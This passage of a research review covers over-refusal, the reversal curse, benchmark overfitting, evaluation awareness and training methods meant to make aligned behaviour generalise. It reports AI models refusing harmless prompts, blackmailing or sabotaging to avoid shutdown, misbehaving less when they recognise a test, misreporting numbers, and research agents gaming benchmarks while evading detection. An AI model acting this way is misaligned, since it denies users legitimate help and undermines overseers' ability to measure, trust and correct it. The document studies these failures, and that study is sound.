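The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a test with 250 harmless prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B Chat fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%.

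The linear example of the smallest update shows how this can happen. If the word "kill" is a stronger feature of the harmful training requests than the intention to hurt someone, a model trained on refusals will mostly learn to respond to the word. More refusals of the same kind do not correct this. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred safety examples made fine-tuned LLaMA models much safer, but that too many made them refuse harmless requests worded like unsafe ones.

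Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found in *OR-Bench* that, across a few dozen models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. If many models differ mainly in how readily they refuse, a developer who tests only with harmful requests will mistake a general reluctance to answer for good judgement.

The trade-off is not inevitable. Contrasting examples, in which the model helps with a harmless request that contains the same alarming word, encourage it to respond to the intention behind a request rather than to the word. Bhalla and colleagues' reward shaping also largely avoided the trade-off.

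### Facts learned in one direction

A model can fail to recall a trained fact when the word order changes. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people, such as who had composed a piece of music, with each fact in 30 different wordings. For facts that put the description before the name in training, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

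Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, while the reversed question depends on the probability of A after B. For a consistent set of beliefs, Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A)\,P(B\mid A)}{P(B)}$$

By Bayes' rule, if P(B | A) rises from 0.001 to 0.5 while P(A) and P(B) stay the same, P(A | B) must become 500 times as large. SFT does not enforce this rule. It changes the weights so that the model produces B when it reads A, but this change may have almost no effect when the model reads B. In neural tangent kernel terms, the overlap between the two inputs is then close to zero.

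Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,573 pairs of celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This comparison is less controlled than the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. The reversal curse is weaker in newer models but still present. Queen and Zou classify it as weakened, along with failures on questions that require two facts in succession.

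Models seldom have this difficulty with a fact in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) wrote collections of facts with made-up words, so that knowledge from pre-training could not help. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a collection or put the same documents in its prompt, and asked it the same questions either way.

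The model handled simple reversals almost perfectly when the documents were in its prompt, but very poorly after fine-tuning. It also did better with the documents in its prompt on syllogisms, where it had to combine two statements to reach a third. A likely reason is that the model can use a fact in its prompt in whichever direction the question requires, whereas training has to store in advance whatever later questions will need.

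The fine-tuned model could answer some of the questions when the reversed facts belonged to a larger, consistent structure of categories and properties. The researchers also had the model draw inferences from the documents in its prompt and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data, which usually improved the results. For reversals, the added text can include the fact in the missing order, so the model no longer has to infer it from its weights.

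### Fitting a benchmark

Post-training can also make a model good at a particular test but less good at the skill the test represents. IFEval, for example, covers only 25 types of checkable constraint, so developers can easily generate training prompts with the same types and reward the model for passing the same checks.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to test whether the skill extends to 58 new types of constraint, which can also be checked automatically. Tülu 3 8B, whose RL training had used IFEval's constraint types, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. Strong commercial models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

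The gap of more than 50 points overstates the overfitting, because some of the new constraints are harder. A change to the training gives better evidence. Further RL on a wider variety of constraints, none of them from IFBench, raised Tülu 3's score to 92.2% on IFEval and about 45% on IFBench. The more varied training therefore taught part of the general skill that the original recipe had not. But the models also tended to satisfy the constraint at the expense of the rest of the request, which is another case of over-optimisation.

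A new version of a test gives a cleaner comparison if it is as hard as the original. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made a new version of GSM8K, called GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from AI, and the researchers matched them to the originals in number of steps, size of answers and how often people solved them.

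Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new arithmetic problems than on the original test (the paper's first draft reported drops of up to 13 points). Scores fell for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic reasoning in addition to learning the test.

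With about 1,200 problems in each set and an accuracy near 60%, chance can produce a difference of almost 4 points, so a small drop in one model is weak evidence of a real difference. Memorisation probably explains part of the larger drops, because models that gave the original GSM8K text a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems. The comparison can't show whether the models had seen that text in pre-training or in post-training.

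### When a model recognises the test

A fixed alignment test uses a model's behaviour in prepared situations to estimate its behaviour in real ones, which works only if the model treats the two alike. Training on the test can make the estimate unreliable. For instance, a model trained directly on a blackmail test may learn to avoid blackmail only in situations like those in the test. The estimate can also be unreliable if the model recognises that it is being tested, even if the test was never in its training data.

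Suppose a model cheats on 20% of real tasks but on only 2% of those it believes are tests, and it recognises 90% of the test tasks. The measured cheating rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%, which is less than a fifth of the real rate. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make this figure more precise without bringing it closer to 20%.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole task histories before restoring limited access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published that December, describes how the company uses fixed tests to measure known risks. It also monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and has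 auditors actively search for misconduct.

Recognising that it is being tested does not always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

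Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. A model that treats a safety test as a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work, and the test would then exaggerate the danger.

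In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. These results differ from Hsu and Arnesen's but do not necessarily contradict them, because the added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

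Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the tasks in peralice's wider set, but this low rate was partly misleading. In some attempts, the model misreported the numbers in its own code, which at first made correct verdicts of cheating look like grading errors. It also exploited weaknesses in the scoring of a separate task that had no planted temptation to cheat.

Experiments that change models' awareness of being tested suggest that such awareness can hide misconduct. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that reducing this awareness increased covert misbehaviour, and that adding it had the opposite effect. Comparing runs in which a model does and doesn't mention a test gives weaker evidence. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in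 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to interpret. A model may also suspect a test without saying so.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys possible remedies. Developers can make tests more like real use, keep information about tests out of the training data, or suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Suppression makes the tested model different from the one people will use, and it may affect more than awareness. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and production directly, which avoids this problem but requires comparable decisions from real use, so it works only with a model that people are already using.

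## Training methods meant to make good behaviour carry over

Training a model on near-copies of a test can raise its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere, so researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have looked for training methods that also improve behaviour in situations unlike the training examples.

### Near-copies of a test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. When these models worked as agents in fictional companies, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their shutdown. The researchers tested models in three scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

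The researchers first had Claude generate many scenarios much like those in the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them with supervised fine-tuning. The model's rate of misconduct fell only to 15%, even though every training example showed the right choice in such a scenario.

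Better answers to the same kind of prompt had a much larger effect. The researchers generated these answers with an added instruction to be open about uncertainty, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. Training on the answers, with the instruction removed, reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant made the right choice in both sets of answers, but gave more attention to the ethics in the new set. In one of the original answers, an AI that inspects boats mostly considered what would happen to its goals if a rival replaced it, and rejected sabotage only at the end. In a new answer, an AI in a similar position reasoned that changing performance data would be falsification, and planned to openly challenge an unfair comparison.

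The persona selection model suggests why the reasons might matter. An assistant that rejects sabotage on principle can make the same choice as one that merely sees no advantage in it, so the choice alone is weak evidence about the assistant's character. The stated reasons distinguish the two. They appeared in the visible answer because the researchers had switched off the model's separate chain of thought.

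Kutasov and colleagues lowered misconduct further by putting an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers during training. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, in which the training answers obey the bad instruction.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the user, rather than the model, could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automatic responses to cyberattacks. These responses can cut off customers by mistake. The assistant declines to pick a number because the grid's operators and leaders should make that decision, then suggests ways to speed up human approval.

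Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%. Training on near-copies of the test with good reasons needed 85 million tokens to reach the same rate. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of near-copies.

Anthropic's released models provide some further evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is more convincing.

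Claude wrote the advice starting from sections of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes Claude's intended values and conduct. It drafted a user's question, revised the question, answered it using the constitution, and then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Leaving out the revision of the question raised misconduct only from 1% to 2%, which could be chance. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to the original 22%. The choice of subject and format therefore achieved very little without high-quality answers.

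The advice data are closer to the test than they appear. Before Claude generated the questions, the researchers had described the failure that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The model had to transfer the lesson from advising to acting and from chat to tool use, but the ethical subject was partly the same. The broader audit is therefore better evidence of transfer than the three scenarios. Anthropic designed both the training and the audit, so an outside test would be more convincing.

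### Why the earlier safety training left a gap

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original misconduct. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have been a side effect of training for other abilities, or the safety training might have been incomplete, so that the model fell back on habits from pre-training. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of chats without tools, so when the model was given an agent's task and threatened with replacement, it may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction.

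In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supported this explanation. Safety training had apparently made good behaviour depend partly on the model playing the Claude character, though the model also misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude.

The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. The researchers point out that models became better behaved during later RL, but they used only tasks meant to reduce harm, so those runs can't show whether training in programming or other skills contributed to the problem.

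The researchers also tried to close the gap by changing the safety tasks used in RL. The original tasks contained a harmful request or an attempted jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. They kept the requests unchanged but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task, and a user was always present. Even so, the model improved somewhat faster on the three agent scenarios than with the original tasks alone.

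The linear account of fine-tuning offers a possible reason. If no safety example mentions tools, the absence of tools is a feature they share, and training may make the model's caution depend partly on it. Safety examples with unused tools weaken that dependence. The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the tools.

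### Documents that describe good conduct

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on machine-written text that resembles its pre-training data. Kutasov and colleagues used it to change how a base model predicts AIs will behave, before the model was trained to be an assistant. Some documents were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed Claude's constitution, a few of them critically. Others were stories about AIs that behaved well, none of which focused on blackmail.

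After this stage, the researchers trained the models with SFT on ordinary chats. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at about 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tried. They also tested about 12,000 stories in which AIs stayed calm in difficult conversations or set healthy boundaries. Adding these to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

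Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from chats with the same information, possibly because training a model on assistant answers that contain facts it doesn't know can teach it that assistants make things up, as some research on hallucination suggests. Documents carry less of this risk because models learned most of their knowledge from similar text.

A model might learn to recite such documents without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less, which they took as evidence against mere memorisation. But training on more documents should improve both recall and behaviour, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, so these models had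 not fully adopted the character that the documents describe.

### Model spec midtraining

A model spec is a document, like Claude's constitution, that sets out how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a spec after pre-training and before SFT on demonstrations. They ran the Anthropic experiment with cheese preferences, which shows most clearly what the documents contribute because the demonstrations were identical.

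Both models were copies of Llama 3.1 8B. After SFT on preferences such as cream cheese over Brie, the model trained on the affordability documents also favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the patriotic documents became more supportive of pro-American positions on economics and culture. The documents had a smaller effect when the researchers used only general instruction data, without the cheese demonstrations.

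In terms of the linear model, the documents seem to have strengthened one of several features that the demonstrations shared. A developer with a thousand courteous cooking answers could try the same approach by first training on documents that explain courtesy as respect for anyone who needs help. Courtesy in later answers about car repairs would count as transfer only if the documents had left out that subject.

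Li and colleagues also tested the method on misconduct by agents. They wrote a spec that explained why a model should not put its own survival or goals first, trained two Qwen models on documents about the spec, and then fine-tuned the models on single exchanges. They compared this with a strong baseline, SFT on answers that included chain-of-thought reasoning about the spec. The table shows the average rates of misconduct.

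| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with reasoning about the spec | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

Combining the documents with SFT worked much better than using either alone. As with the advice data, the model had to transfer what it learned from chat to agentic work. However, the training and test overlapped in subject, because the spec discussed self-preservation and the model faced replacement in the test.

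The advantage also depended on the amount of SFT data. The researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of SFT examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen3-32B needed only about a tenth as many reasoning examples to reach a similar rate of misconduct. With the most examples, both methods brought misconduct close to zero. Either the documents were no longer necessary or the test was too easy to show their benefit, and a harder test would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

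The method can also be used to compare specs. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed rules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its rules this way in 20% of cases with only the five rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

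### Documents followed by reasoning training

A negative result from OpenAI suggests that the effect of synthetic documents can fade. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and the third on none. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

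On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. On more distant chat tests, good and bad documents usually had similar effects, and the copies trained on either kind behaved at least as well as the model trained without documents. On tests with agents, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. The researchers suggest that the documents made AI misconduct a more prominent subject for the model, whether the AIs in them chose well or badly.

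This does not necessarily contradict the Anthropic experiments. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about many AIs, while Anthropic's documents explained the principles of a particular assistant. OpenAI also left out the demonstrations of good behaviour that Li and colleagues found essential to their best results. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived RL, but this RL was aimed at reducing harm, which is a much easier test of durability than the long training in other skills that OpenAI included.

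Documents about AI misconduct might also help a model recognise a test, so that it behaves better only when it suspects one. OpenAI did not control for this. The models in *Teaching Claude Why* could not have read about the blackmail scenario in pre-training, because Anthropic had not yet published it, but they might still have learned to recognise artificial temptations. Good behaviour on agent tasks drawn from real use would be a better sign of transfer.

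### Rewarding beneficial traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment that rewarded good behaviour directly. The researchers listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 subject areas. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the response. In one, a user cannot find a medical trial that the assistant cited and asks whether it is real. A response earns reward for withdrawing the claim plainly and offering only claims the user can check.

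These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and ordinary RL tasks made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on ordinary tasks. The researchers compared the two on 53 evaluations of honesty, safety, reward hacking, health advice and other behaviour. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model was significantly worse on three.

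Two more runs tested whether this came from overlap in subject matter. In one, all the trait conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. In the other run, the researchers removed health and science from the trait data, and the model still gave better answers about health. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the transfer from health-only training as the beneficial counterpart of the emergent misalignment seen after training on bad medical advice.

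The trait rewards seem to have been essential. With them, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, it did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

More frequent refusals explain only part of the trait-trained model's gain. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusal rate in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When the researchers considered only cases in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

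A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being evaluated. To make this less likely, the researchers used data from real users in 16 of the 53 evaluations. The trait-trained model improved on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some of the larger gain may therefore be specific to artificial tests, although the two groups of evaluations also measured different things. Evaluations based on past chats may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in long tasks with tools.

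The model may instead have learned to work out what a grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was always rewarded with a coin at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. They use synthetic documents to give models contrasting beliefs and measure how much the models' behaviour aims at reward. A similar test could give copies of the trait-trained model opposite beliefs about what graders want. If the copies stayed honest under both beliefs, honesty would explain their behaviour better than grader-pleasing.

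The published error bars cover variation between test questions, not between training runs. The trait-trained model also scored 30.5% on a software-engineering test, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. Honesty training probably did not cause so large an improvement in programming, so this run may have gone better in general. Luck probably does not explain all the results, because the runs with trait rewards improved and the run with general helpfulness rewards did not.

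### Resistance to harmful training

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the good behaviour. A prompt to give bad medical advice lowered the baseline model's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt that asked for careful advice, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

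They also fine-tuned two models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model without RL | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

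The trait-trained model learned much of the narrow bad behaviour, but the behaviour spread much less to other subjects. By contrast, when Nadaf removed the persona subspace from a model, the model did not learn the narrow behaviour at all. In the trait-training experiment, though, the comparison model had received no RL, so the resistance may come from long RL in general. To isolate the effect of the trait rewards, the researchers would need to fine-tune the ordinary RL baseline on the same bad advice.

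### An open replication

OpenAI did not release the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They published their data, code and models in December. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, or 51,200 responses in total.

The main results held for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It showed more of the beneficial traits in subjects outside the training data, did better on alignment tests and became more resistant to harmful persona prompts. The effects were much weaker on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Inkling-2-Small, so the clear successes in both studies were on OpenAI models.

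Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for the other two models, and that newer models have less room to improve. A model that starts at 95% on a test can gain only 5 points, so even an effective method would look weak. An ineffective method would also produce small gains, but harder tests could distinguish the two cases. Training the same models on better data would test whether data quality was the problem.

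### Automated researchers

Designing this kind of training takes many rounds of trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten problems, including flattery, deception and reward hacking, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, training the model for about 30 minutes at a time and sharing their results. The rules prohibited training on benchmark data or on answers from stronger models.

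The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks per problem, but not the test questions. For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_{b,0}}{1-s_{b,0}}$$

Here s_b is the trained model's score and s_{b,0} is its score before training, both on a scale where 1 is perfect. An improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a c_b of 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the c_b values, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. For two benchmarks with c_b values of 0.64 and 0.04, the geometric mean is 0.16, whereas the ordinary average is 0.34.

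The researchers also kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method with the best visible score did better than the untrained model. Some hidden tests were fairly close to the visible ones, such as new games from the same collection for power seeking. Others differed more, such as resisting malicious instructions while using tools after training on simpler cases. The selected methods also worked on larger models, and they did better in almost all comparisons when tested in new conversations invented by an AI auditor. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

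For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that had human ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each measured score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would overstate the true one by about 5 points on average. Testing the chosen method again on new questions would remove this bias. In another comparison, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

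Some of the methods may have damaged other abilities. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores in general knowledge, maths or instruction following, but the tests were too small to detect moderate losses reliably. IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. About three quarters of the agents' methods used the small models' own outputs, which should help keep a model close to its starting point but evidently did not prevent these losses.

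The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent trained the same model again in the hope of a lucky score. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data while trying to avoid detection, which could make overfitting look like transfer. None of the methods the researchers reported as final results came from cheating.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, and its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. With that dataset, the model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Unlike in the main experiments, Sonnet 5 had optimised for this kind of audit, so the score is weaker evidence of transfer. Chen and colleagues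 did not test whether the improvements would survive long RL on other tasks. Most of the effect of OpenAI's documents had disappeared after such training.
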